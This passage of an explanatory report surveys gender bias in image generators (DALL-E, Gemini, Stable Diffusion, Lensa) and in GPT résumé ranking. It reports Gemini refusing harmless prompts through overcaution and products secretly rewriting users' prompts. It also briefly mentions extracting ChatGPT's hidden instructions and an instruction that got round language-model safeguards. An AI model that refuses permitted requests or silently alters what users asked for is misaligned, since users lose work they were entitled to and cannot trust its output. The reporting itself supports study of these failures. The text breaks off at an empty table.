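OpenAI kept the filter but, during training, gave more weight to the kinds of pictures the filter had disproportionately removed. In OpenAI's example, a collection is half cat pictures and half dog pictures, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving two cats for every dog. Counting each remaining dog picture twice in training restores the balance.

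Real pictures don't come in such tidy groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, using equal samples of both. Each picture in the filtered collection then received the weight

P(unfiltered) / P(filtered)

where the two probabilities are the classifier's estimates for that picture. If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a picture came from the unfiltered collection, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Pictures of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each survivor has to count for four. In the pet example, dogs would get a weight of 1.5 and cats 0.75, which is the same two-to-one ratio.

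This works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's exact rule, so every picture that had passed the filter would get the same weight and the balance wouldn't change. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier, built on a small version of CLIP, that could recognise broad kinds of picture but not the precise line between what the filter kept and removed. A harmless picture that resembles many deleted ones gets extra weight.

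After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had found. Weighting the data shrank the reductions in the two words' frequency from 14% and 6% to 1% and −1%. (OpenAI lists the words in a different order the second time, so it isn't clear which new figure belongs to which word.) If women and men had started in equal numbers, women's share would now be within half a percentage point of 50%.

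The method tries to undo only the filter's effects. The unfiltered model already drew mostly male CEOs, and OpenAI left that bias to be addressed by other methods. Weights also can't restore any kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

For its next model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This left more pictures to train on and, OpenAI says, reduced the model's bias against generating women, though the company published no figures for that improvement.

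### Words that users didn't write

In July 2022, OpenAI announced another remedy for DALL-E 2, this time applied to the user's request rather than the training data. When a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", DALL-E 2 would now generate people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population. In an internal evaluation, after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

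OpenAI didn't publish the percentages behind that figure. At most about 8% of users can have said so before the change, because a twelvefold increase can't take the share above 100%. The share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The question also combined gender with race and other traits, so the result doesn't show how much the share of women in the images rose.

OpenAI didn't explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes how Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man above the words "BLACK MALE". Because Zhang's prompt was unfinished, any words the product added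 at the end became the text of the sign. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless the prompt did, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the product added a race and a gender to prompts that didn't specify them, "with weights based on the world's population". Because about half the world's population is female, OpenAI had in effect chosen to show close to equal numbers of women and men in every job, from firefighters to nurses, instead of matching the real workforce.

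In a 2023 audit, Luccioni and colleagues found that women made up only 6% of DALL-E 2's pictures of people in jobs that American men and women hold about equally. The share would have been around half if DALL-E 2 had been adding genders to those prompts in world proportions. Either the technique didn't cover the way the auditors accessed DALL-E 2 or the wording of their prompts, or it was no longer working as OpenAI had described.

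With DALL-E 3 in 2023, OpenAI made prompt rewriting a standard step. When a user asks ChatGPT for a picture, ChatGPT writes a longer, more detailed prompt for the image model. In early trials, OpenAI found that the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female, so it adjusted ChatGPT's instructions to specify more diverse people when the user's prompt didn't describe them.

Conitzer and Leben published part of those instructions in February 2024, on an Oxford University website about AI ethics. Leben had extracted them from ChatGPT two months earlier. Under the instructions, ChatGPT was to avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender or race, and to choose among possible "DESCENTS with EQUAL probability". The six examples included both "Caucasian" and "White", so a third of the people would be white if ChatGPT followed the rule literally. The 2022 weights were instead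 based on world population. OpenAI had announced neither the weights nor the new rule to users.

Conitzer found that OpenAI had removed the rule a month after Leben saw it. The removal may help explain why audits of DALL-E 3 disagree so badly. Leppälampi and colleagues got mostly men through ChatGPT after the removal, while Hammad and Sowah got mostly women through the programmers' interface, which still added genders to their prompts. One paragraph of hidden text could therefore have shifted the same model's output from mostly men to mostly women, though testing this properly would require sending the same prompts with and without the rule. *INFELM* (2025), another comparison of image models, ranked DALL-E 3 best on gender among those it tested but found its skin tones polarised.

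OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting prompts had drawbacks. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. The company warned that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and go against what a user wanted. Describing one person could also affect how another looked. In a picture of a woman playing the violin beside a guitarist, calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian too.

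OpenAI also had a stronger version available. The company scored several set-ups on how well they followed its guidelines for varied prompts, though the scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. ChatGPT's original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. When a second language model rewrote the prompt again, the score rose to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone because the extra step would have made the product slower and more complex.

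### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot use the image model Imagen 2 to generate pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. Gizmodo (2024) reported images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with apparent refusals to draw white people. Google paused all generation of people in Gemini on Thursday, 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

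The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained the company's intent in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one type of person. But a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people from a particular culture or period, should get what they asked for.

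Raghavan said the tuning that made Gemini vary the people in its pictures failed to account for requests where variety was clearly wrong, which fits the Viking images. He also said the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

These faults need different fixes. A prompt for Vikings names no race, so a simple check for missing traits would class it as underspecified, just like "a firefighter". The product has to account for the historical setting, which narrows the choice. The refusals came from misjudging what might offend, so better handling of history wouldn't have prevented them.

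Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", so his account doesn't show whether Google added words to users' prompts, as OpenAI did, or trained the model itself to vary the people in its pictures. The complaints in these news reports were about race. The same fault could easily affect gender, because a picture of the men who signed the American Declaration of Independence would be just as wrong if it showed half of them as women. OpenAI warned about this kind of overcorrection when it defended Sora.

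The pause lasted about six months. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers writing in English. Google cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clearer principles and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It didn't describe how the tuning had changed.

In its technical report on Imagen 3, Google mentions testing for pictures that misrepresent groups whose make-up is fixed by history or culture. It says the model behaved as users would expect, but gives no numbers. Google still aimed for variety, and in its test of 140 professions, the share of feminine-looking people rose from 30% with Imagen 2 to 36% with Imagen 3.

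### Whether companies should change the prompt

The best argument for rewriting prompts is that a company influences who appears even when it passes the prompt "a judge" to its model unchanged, because it chose the training pictures, the filters and the guidance setting. Balestri goes further, calling the resulting picture "a normative statement" about who counts as a default person.

If an image generator's default output shows women as only 3% of judges, leaving prompts unchanged keeps a skew that few users asked for. A company can also apply prompt rewriting to a finished model without retraining it. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had a language model rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The pictures became more diverse and less biased relative to population statistics, especially with the less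 advanced generators, but with elaborate prompts the results sometimes differed from what the user wanted.

After the Gemini episode, the main objection was that the images were inaccurate. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much accuracy is lost when diversity instructions are added to prompts. They used 756 groups of people from historical events, 156 of them chosen to test gender, and asked DALL-E 3 for the faces of representative members of each group, with and without a phrase saying that people of any gender or race could belong to it. In a third version, a language model first looked up the group's real make-up on Wikipedia. Software labelled the faces, and the researchers checked whether each gender or racial group was correctly present or absent.

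| Prompt for DALL-E 3 | Correct on gender | Correct on race |
|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 78.4% | 64.9% |
| Diversity phrase | 69.7% | 56.4% |
| Diversity phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 79.3% | 69.5% |

The phrase lowered both scores by almost nine points, but looking up facts raised them by more than that. A product can therefore encourage variety without becoming less accurate about history if it checks the facts first. Even without the phrase, about a third of the answers on race were wrong, as the top row shows. Some of those errors may come from OpenAI's rewriting of the prompts, which the researchers couldn't switch off.

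Another objection, which applies even when the picture is accurate, is that users did not consent to the changes. In *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"*, Salvaggio complains that users expect their words to determine the picture, while OpenAI treats them as a suggestion and changes them before they reach the model.

The newsletter article *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) collects examples of unwanted changes. In January 2024, a developer using DALL-E 3 asked for an image of a child named Kate making pizza with friends, and reported that the rewritten prompt had labelled the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. All five labels appear in the instructions that Leben had extracted from ChatGPT.

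Automatic rewriting can also hinder people who know exactly what they want. Popular AI cites an experiment in which 1,891 participants tried to reproduce target images. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but automatic rewriting cut that advantage by 58%. The experiment covered all kinds of rewriting, so it doesn't show the effect of adding gender terms alone. The consent objection is strongest when a rewrite contradicts something the user specified, and weaker when the user left gender open, because the model would have supplied one anyway.

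Disclosing the changes would address much of this objection. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist in 2022 that secrecy made it hard for the public to judge how much bias a model had. According to Popular AI, programmers who use OpenAI's current interface can read the rewritten prompt in a field called "revised_prompt". Nizam and Davis's system records every change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, commits the company to further transparency when it significantly changes that behaviour through hidden instructions. Ordinary users would benefit most from seeing the full prompt beside the picture and being able to switch the changes off.

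In the same New Scientist article, Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the 2022 technique "a sticking plaster" that made the model seem less biased without changing the culture behind the training data. The technique does leave the model's associations in place, and they can reappear if OpenAI stops adding words to prompts, as may have happened with DALL-E 3. But changing the culture would take much longer than changing a product.

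### Hidden instructions that add stereotypes

Hidden instructions can affect gender even when companies don't write them to increase diversity. Many newer image models pass the prompt through a language model, which has standing instructions (a "system prompt") on how to interpret it. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four open models of this kind with four that lack this step, using 1,024 prompts and generating ten pictures per prompt with each model. The models with this step followed prompts more closely, but the people in their pictures were less varied in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance taken together.

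The eight models also differ in their training data, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Park and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, where they removed only the hidden instructions. The encoded versions of neutral job prompts then had weaker gender associations, and gendered words were less common when the researchers decoded them into text. With the instructions in place, the decoded text and the finished picture agreed on demographic traits 64% of the time. This suggests that some of the skew arises before image generation starts, though agreement alone doesn't prove it.

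Their remedy, FairPro, has the language model identify the likely stereotypes in each prompt and write new instructions for it. If the user specifies a female engineer, the engineer stays female, but her age and ethnicity can vary. FairPro reduced the combined bias score at every level of prompt detail. It hardly changed how well the models followed general prompts (Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.877 to 0.874) and added between 5% and 23% to the computing time.

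### What OpenAI and Google report about newer models

OpenAI's most detailed figures on gender date from March 2025, when it replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two generators.

| | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men, when the prompt asked for one person | 86% | 79% |
| Men, when the prompt asked for a group | 61% | 56% |
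| One-person prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Historical and similar prompts drawn as expected | 92% | 97% |

Women made up 14% of the people DALL-E 3 drew, very close to the 13% that Leppälampi and colleagues counted. That share is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 statement that the people the model drew tended to be female. The difference may be because early users wrote their own prompts, while the 2025 test used prompts such as "a doctor".

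The third row is the most revealing because it shows that 54% of the prompts produced only one gender. If GPT-4o had drawn men 79% of the time whatever the prompt, the chance of getting 20 men in a row would have been 0.79^20, or less than 1%, and nearly every prompt would have produced both genders. The model must have been tying gender closely to the particular job or description, as the audits of other generators also found.

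The new model did better on both variety and historical accuracy, which supports Wan and colleagues' finding that the two needn't conflict. OpenAI wrote that it didn't consider any one balance correct, and that it eventually wanted to adapt pictures to the user's location when the prompt left details open. It acknowledged that the results still favoured men and planned to track its progress with the same measures.

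OpenAI's later documents don't report that progress. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, give detailed results on how well the product blocks sexual, violent and other prohibited images, but neither includes a count by gender or race. OpenAI also says it used classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data for Images 2.5. The same kind of filter removed more women than men in 2022, but OpenAI doesn't mention checking for that effect or reweighting the data.

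Google has also become less specific. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* lists representation among the subjects that specialised teams evaluated. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) both advertise "historically accurate scenes", which Gemini got wrong in 2024, but contain no figures on the gender of the people the models draw. In Balestri's test of "a person" and similar phrases, OpenAI's model drew mostly men and Google's drew almost only women. Neither company has published the data or the hidden instructions that outsiders would need to explain the difference.

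## How women are shown: sexualisation, beauty and expression

Most of the audits so far counted how many women a generator drew. A generator can do well on that count and still draw women half-dressed, much younger than the men, or smiling at the camera while the men work. In December 2022, reporters found that a phone app was drawing women half-dressed.

### Lensa's avatars

Lensa had been a photo-editing app since 2018. In November 2022 its maker, Prisma Labs, added a feature that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into fantasy portraits. Users uploaded 10 to 20 photos and chose a gender, according to *Avatars Gone Wild*. Prisma told the Wall Street Journal that more than 17 million people had downloaded the app within weeks (O'Brien, 2022, *'Magic' AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm*).

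MIT Technology Review reporter Melissa Heikkilä (2022) submitted her selfies and got 100 AI-generated avatars. Sixteen were topless, and another 14 showed her in very skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. Heikkilä has Asian heritage, and many of the pictures resembled generic women from anime or video games. A colleague with Chinese heritage got similar results, while a white female colleague got only a couple of nudes. Other colleagues were shown as astronauts and warriors.

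Heikkilä then told the app she was male. Most of the new avatars wore clothes and looked assertive, and several had white coats like a chef's or a doctor's. But MIT Technology Review reported that the male setting also produced some images of nude women.

Heikkilä's comparison kept the person the same and changed only the gender setting, so it is better evidence of a gender difference than a comparison with male colleagues, but it doesn't show where the difference came from. Heikkilä suspected that the male setting used different hidden prompts, and the app's styles had labels such as "fairy princess" and "astronaut". If Prisma gave the fairy prompts only to women, some of the difference came from Prisma rather than Stable Diffusion. The 100 avatars were all made from one person's photos, so they can't give a rate for women in general.

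Prisma said that "sporadic sexualization" happened to people of all genders, and blamed the unfiltered web data behind Stable Diffusion. It told the Journal that results "highly depend on the quality of inputs", but the experience of one customer, Sarah White, counts against that. White bought three batches, 350 pictures in all, and changed the photos she uploaded each time to find out what was going wrong. She was fully clothed in every photo, and one batch used only her face, but O'Brien reports that a number of the results were topless.

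Stability AI replied that it had released the model with a safety filter, which would have removed such pictures but which Lensa didn't appear to have used. That weakens Prisma's defence considerably, since the company could have blocked the nudes whatever the model had learned. But a nudity filter wouldn't have made the app show women in space suits.

### Sexualisation by nationality

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 directly rather than through an app. They used 136 prompts, such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from India", and generated 50 pictures for each. They hadn't planned to study sexualisation, but the safety filter kept replacing pictures of some women with black squares, including 17 of the 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Peru and Venezuela.

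They then used a classifier to score each picture from 0 to 1 in five categories, including "neutral" and "sexy" (sexually explicit but not pornographic). The average "sexy" score was 0.04 for men and 0.26 for women, but this varied widely by country.

| Country named in the prompt for a woman | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
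| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| United Kingdom | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The order of the countries is probably more reliable than the exact scores. Ghosh and Caliskan describe the scores as probabilities of the five categories. If each picture falls into just one category, its scores should add up to 1, and so should the averages. But two of Colombia's five averages alone add up to 1.24, so something in the scoring or averaging must differ from the description.

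The classifier may also be biased. Ghosh and Caliskan respond that earlier research found it misses pictures people consider explicit, which suggests that its scores are too low overall. That doesn't settle the comparison between countries, because the classifier could miss many explicit pictures and still score, say, bare arms or tanned skin too highly. Their own inspection of the pictures gives the comparison some support, as American and European women mostly appeared in headshots, while the pictures of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips.

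Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that the model sexualises women of colour, and name Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women. The table supports this strongly for the four Latin American countries, including Mexico, but only weakly for India. The Egyptian women scored slightly lower than the American women, and the Ethiopian and Japanese women scored lower than the British women.

The low score for Japan doesn't contradict Heikkilä's results, because the tests differed. Lensa produced fantasy art, while Ghosh and Caliskan asked for photographs and used a later version of the model, released after Stability AI had changed how it filtered the training data. The words "Asian" and "from Japan" may also appear in very different captions. Generalising from one product or one nationality is therefore risky.

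### Beauty

The Washington Post has published two investigations of image generators. The first, in November 2023, tested Stable Diffusion XL after Stability AI said it had reduced bias in that version. The model's pictures of "a productive person" all showed men, most of them white and in suits.

*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) reports a similar result from the same model in 2025. Of the model's 64 portraits of "a person", 56 showed women, but all 64 portraits of "a competent person" showed men. A model that draws many women may therefore stop drawing them when the prompt praises the person's ability.

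The second investigation, The Washington Post's *What AI thinks a beautiful woman looks like* (May 2024), examined how image generators depict women described as beautiful. The reporters gave dozens of prompts to DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. For each prompt, they randomly selected 50 images per model, 150 in total, and recorded body type, skin tone, signs of ageing and other features by hand. At least two team members reviewed each categorisation.

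All 150 "beautiful" women were thin. Only three (2%) showed visible signs of ageing, and 9% had dark skin. By the rule of thumb given earlier (3 divided by n), the true share of women in their images who aren't thin could be at most about 2% for the three generators together, or 6% for any one generator.

The prompt "normal woman" doesn't ask for beauty, so its results are more revealing than the conventional ideal that a prompt for beauty produces. Of the "normal" women, 93% were thin, though nearly 40% had wrinkles or grey hair. Midjourney's were all thin, and 98% had light skin. For "ugly woman", the share of thin women fell to 49%, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion almost always drew someone old.

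The generators differed more on skin tone than on weight. According to Schonauer (2024), in *State of the Art*, 62% of the beautiful women DALL-E generated had a medium skin tone. That is 31 pictures, more than half of the roughly 58 that the Washington Post counted across all three models, so the other two must have generated medium skin only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI adds ethnic groups to prompts, which could explain the difference. If so, the additions changed skin tone but not body type, which matches what Abran Maldonado, an artist who works with these tools, told the Post: "Everything is the same, just the skin tone got swapped."

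Naming an unusual feature didn't reliably produce it. Fewer than a quarter of the women drawn for "a woman with a wide nose" had a realistic wide nose, and fewer than 10% of those drawn for "single fold eyelids", which are common among people of Asian descent, had them. Image models usually draw a woman when asked for one, but they are much less reliable with requests about her face, so users can't count on prompts to get around the narrow ideal.

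OpenAI had acknowledged in October 2023 that DALL-E favoured "stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty" and that this could harm people's body image. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI told the reporters that the company was trying to steer the model's behaviour instead of adding words to prompts. Google, Midjourney and Stability AI didn't respond.

These published results include no pictures of handsome or normal men, so they show a narrow ideal for women but not whether it is narrower than the ideal for men. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) included men and non-binary people as well as women. The researchers wrote 1,496 short descriptions, such as a man, woman or non-binary person with bright blue eyes, and had three language models expand each one. Two newer image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, produced 5,984 pictures from the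 short and expanded versions. Women and non-binary people who use social media rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three raters for each.

The raters put 74% of the people in a younger age group and 86.5% in the lighter skin tones. Explicit content appeared in 22% of the pictures. The non-binary people in the pictures looked younger and more sexualised than the others. Prompts that mentioned traits people consider unattractive, such as a wide nose or frizzy hair, produced more sexualised pictures for every gender, which nobody has explained.

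Every prompt described someone's appearance, so the 22% isn't a rate for everyday use. Dinkar and colleagues write that they made no attempt to get around safety training, but they did add an instruction to stop the language models' safeguards from interfering. That instruction may have made some of the expanded descriptions more suggestive.

### Smiles, tilted heads and age

Ordinary portraits also differ by gender, though less obviously. Zhou and colleagues, whose comparison of job pictures with Google's is described earlier, also used software to estimate age and emotion in about 8,000 portraits from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. In all three, the women were younger and smiled more, while the men were older and more often looked neutral or angry. Zhou's team warns that this may make women seem submissive or less competent, but didn't test how viewers react.

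Their comparison has the same weakness as WIRED's count of smiling women in Sora's videos, because the women and men were in different jobs. The software could also be more likely to label a man's face as angry than a woman's with the same expression.

Weinmann and colleagues avoided the first problem by leaving jobs out of their prompts and naming the gender. In March and April 2025, they had DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL make 768 portraits, half of "a man" and half of "a woman". They had planned to count smiles, but everyone smiled in DALL-E's portraits and 97% of people did in Stable Diffusion's, while only two people did in Midjourney's. So they measured how far the mouth curved instead.

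In the two generators that drew smiles, their curve averaged 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 for men. Given how much the smiles varied, a randomly chosen woman would have a broader smile than a randomly chosen man about 70% of the time. This difference is clear but much smaller than in WIRED's job videos, where only women smiled.

They also measured how far people tilted their heads sideways, a pose that psychologists associate with low dominance, and how much of the picture the face filled. Women tilted their heads by 7.7 degrees on average and men by 5.6. Men's faces filled 13% of the picture and women's 10%, so viewers saw relatively more of the women's bodies. However, men and women tilted their heads about equally in Midjourney's images, and their faces filled the same share of the picture in Stable Diffusion's.

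### A man and a woman in the same job

*Strike a POSE*, by Chakraborty and colleagues, compared pictures of women and men in the same occupation. It covered 20 occupations, from electrician to hairdresser, and four open generators. For each occupation and generator, the researchers made 50 pairs of pictures using the same-noise method described earlier, so the prompts within a pair differed only in the gender word.

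Earlier audits of this kind measured features chosen in advance, such as smiles. Here, a language model that can read images described each picture under eight headings, including activity, gaze, clothing and objects, and was told never to mention gender. The researchers turned the recurring phrases into a fixed list of features before comparing men with women, so they couldn't pick the features with the largest gaps. They then checked every picture for every feature.

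They also made portraits of men and women with no job named, which allowed them to split each difference into two parts:

difference in a job = difference with no job named + difference the job adds

In all four generators, the men were more often performing a task or looking down at their work, and more often held the tools of the job. The women were more often idle or posing, and they smiled more. In FLUX.1, pairs in which only the woman smiled were 34 percentage points more common than pairs in which only the man did. Both people in each pair had the same job, so at least part of the difference in smiling comes from gender alone, which answers the objection to WIRED's and Zhou's results.

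Age was the most consistent difference between women and men. Women were younger on average in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator, and the average gap ranged from 1.8 years in one generator to 9.1 in another. In three of the four generators, the gap was wider in better-paid jobs.

The images show women and men in different postures, but the difference is smaller than the paper's example pictures suggest. Those pairs show a man at work beside a woman posing, and the researchers chose them because they had the largest gaps. Across all the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pairs used to check the measurements, Google's Gemini classified women as performing a task 6 percentage points less often than men. With Anthropic's Claude, given the same questions, the gap was 19 points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, and no people labelled the pictures.

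Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the job, and not gender alone, creates the posture gap, because the gap disappears in plain portraits. They note in their supplement that this is partly true by construction, since a person with no job has no task to perform and the gap has to be zero. Head angle is better evidence because anyone can look down, with or without a job, and that gap also appeared only when the prompt named a job.

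Bare shoulders showed the opposite pattern. In plain portraits they were about 60 percentage points more common among women than men, but in job pictures the gap disappeared because people were shown in work clothes. Audits limited to jobs such as doctor and engineer will therefore miss much of the sexualisation found by Heikkilä and by Ghosh and Caliskan, whose prompts didn't call for work clothes.

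Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to remove the differences. Since a picture's layout forms in the first steps of sampling, their method follows the average of the predictions for the man and the woman during those steps, and only then the user's prompt:

early prediction = ½ × (prediction for the man + prediction for the woman)

This removed 58% to 72% of the differences in posture, activity and objects that the job had added, and at least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender. Part of the reduction came from showing fewer men at work. Smiles and clothing form later, so differences in expression and dress shrank by only 13% to 28%. The age gap fell by 29% to 40%.

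### Sexual images in the training data

The usual explanation for the sexualised pictures is that the web is full of them. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) audited LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and found pornography, explicit images of rape and racist slurs among its pictures and captions. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) quotes Google as saying that this audit contributed to the company's decision not to release its first Imagen model, which was trained partly on LAION-400M.

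A model can learn a sexual association from a mostly non-pornographic collection if the pornography is concentrated under particular captions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of all the pictures are pornographic but 30% of those captioned "Asian woman" are. A model that learned its data perfectly would make about 30% of its pictures pornographic when asked for an Asian woman, and hardly any when asked for a landscape. Heikkilä reported in September 2022 that a search of Stable Diffusion's training data for "Asian" returned almost only pornography, which is the kind of imbalance the explanation requires.

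The source of the captions may matter too. The Washington Post says that such collections contain no material from China or India and mostly reflect an American and European view. The claim about China and India seems too strong for LAION-5B, which includes captions in more than 100 languages besides English, but the early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained mainly on English captions. A caption about a Venezuelan woman in that data may well come from a website made for foreign men.

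This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but none of the output studies tested it. MIT Technology Review described both the avatars and the data but didn't trace one to the other. Ghosh and Caliskan didn't search the captions for the countries they tested. They call their results "at least partially indicative" of bias in LAION and add that the dataset alone can't be blamed. The Post's results on thinness and age are even less clearly connected to pornography, and advertising or fashion photographs could explain them just as well. *Strike a POSE* measured when differences form during sampling but didn't trace them to particular training pictures.

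In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training data directly. They trained one image model on several versions of a collection that differed only in the share of unsafe pictures, from 0% to 9.6%. "Unsafe" included nudity and sexual content, but also violence and weapons. Each version of the model produced 10,000 pictures. The share of unsafe ones rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training pictures to 26.4% with the highest share, so unsafe training pictures do cause unsafe output.

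But the increase appeared only with prompts written to provoke unsafe pictures. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe regardless of the training data. This is some evidence against the LAION explanation, because "a woman from Venezuela" is an ordinary prompt. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiment used computer-generated training pictures, which may lack the web's link between certain nationalities and pornography. A safety classifier may also rate a picture of a clothed woman in a sexualised pose as safe. Friedrich and colleagues didn't compare men with women.

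The model behind the 16.6% figure was trained on no pictures labelled unsafe. Even after the researchers removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the output was unsafe. Dinkar and colleagues likewise point out that F-Lite's developers had trained it on pictures they considered safe for work. Deleting pornography therefore reduces the problem but doesn't end it, and it can also remove a disproportionate number of pictures of women, as OpenAI found with DALL-E 2.

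Hobbyists add some of the sexual content after the original training, through small add-ons that teach Stable Diffusion a new style or character. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and add-ons on the website CivitAI. It found that about half of those with readable training captions included at least one sexual tag. Many creators caption their pictures with software that uses the tags of Danbooru, an anime image site, so Danbooru's tagging conventions also end up in models unrelated to anime.

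Researchers could settle whether sexualised pictures in LAION cause a model to sexualise women of particular nationalities by removing those captioned with one nationality and leaving those for another in place. They would then train the same model on the original and edited datasets and compare the images of women it produces.

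## Bloomberg's 2024 test of GPT as a résumé ranker

When a language model ranks job applicants, its bias can keep someone from getting an interview, a more direct harm than a skewed set of pictures can do. In March 2024, nine months after its test of Stable Diffusion, Bloomberg published "OpenAI's GPT Is a Recruiter's Dream Tool. Tests Show There's Racial Bias". Its reporters, whom the data visualisation site FlowingData names as Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti, had asked two OpenAI models to rank near-identical résumés under different names. The headline is about race, but the models also favoured men's or women's names depending on the job.

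### How the reporters ran the test

Bloomberg adapted a method that economists use to test human employers. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). Researchers assign the names at random, so a consistent difference in callbacks must come from the names.

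The reporters put together 800 names, 100 each for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian men and women. They derived the names from North Carolina voter records and census data, according to *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024), Bloomberg's public collection of its code and data. They also took real Fortune 500 job adverts for a human resources (HR) specialist, a software engineer, a retail manager and a financial analyst.

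Aline Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, which disputes the conclusions, quotes the rest of the method. For each job, GPT-4 wrote eight résumés, which the reporters edited to have the same education, years of experience and last job title. In each trial, they gave every résumé a name from a different group, shuffled the order and asked the model to rank the candidates. They ran about 1,000 trials per job with GPT-3.5, then the most widely used version, and repeated the test with GPT-4.

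The shuffling mattered because a group that always came first could otherwise have looked like the models' favourite. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two candidates, and they picked whoever came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time.

### Men's names in HR and retail

Bloomberg reported that GPT "seldom ranked names associated with men as the top candidate" for the HR and retail jobs, fields where women have historically been the majority. For HR, it ranked Hispanic women's names first nearly twice as often as those of any group of men. For the financial analyst job, it chose Asian women's names more than twice as often as Black men's, according to the Online Journalism Awards. It ranked Black women's names first for the software engineering job only 11% of the time.

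No group did badly in every job. For HR, GPT's preference matched the stereotype of the job, much as image models draw nurses as women and pilots as men. But GPT didn't have to fill in missing details as image models do, because every applicant already had a name and a work history.

### A critic's recalculation

Lerner works for interviewing.io, which runs anonymous practice interviews for software engineers and introduces the best performers to employers, regardless of their résumés. The company would benefit if employers lost trust in résumé screening by people or software. But Lerner's objection to Bloomberg is a statistical one that anyone can check.

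An unbiased ranker would put each of the eight groups first 125 times in 1,000 on average, but the counts would vary by chance. Lerner found no significance test in Bloomberg's article, so she calculated a p-value for each job and model from its published counts. A p-value is the probability that an unbiased ranker would produce differences at least as large as those observed, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

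| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
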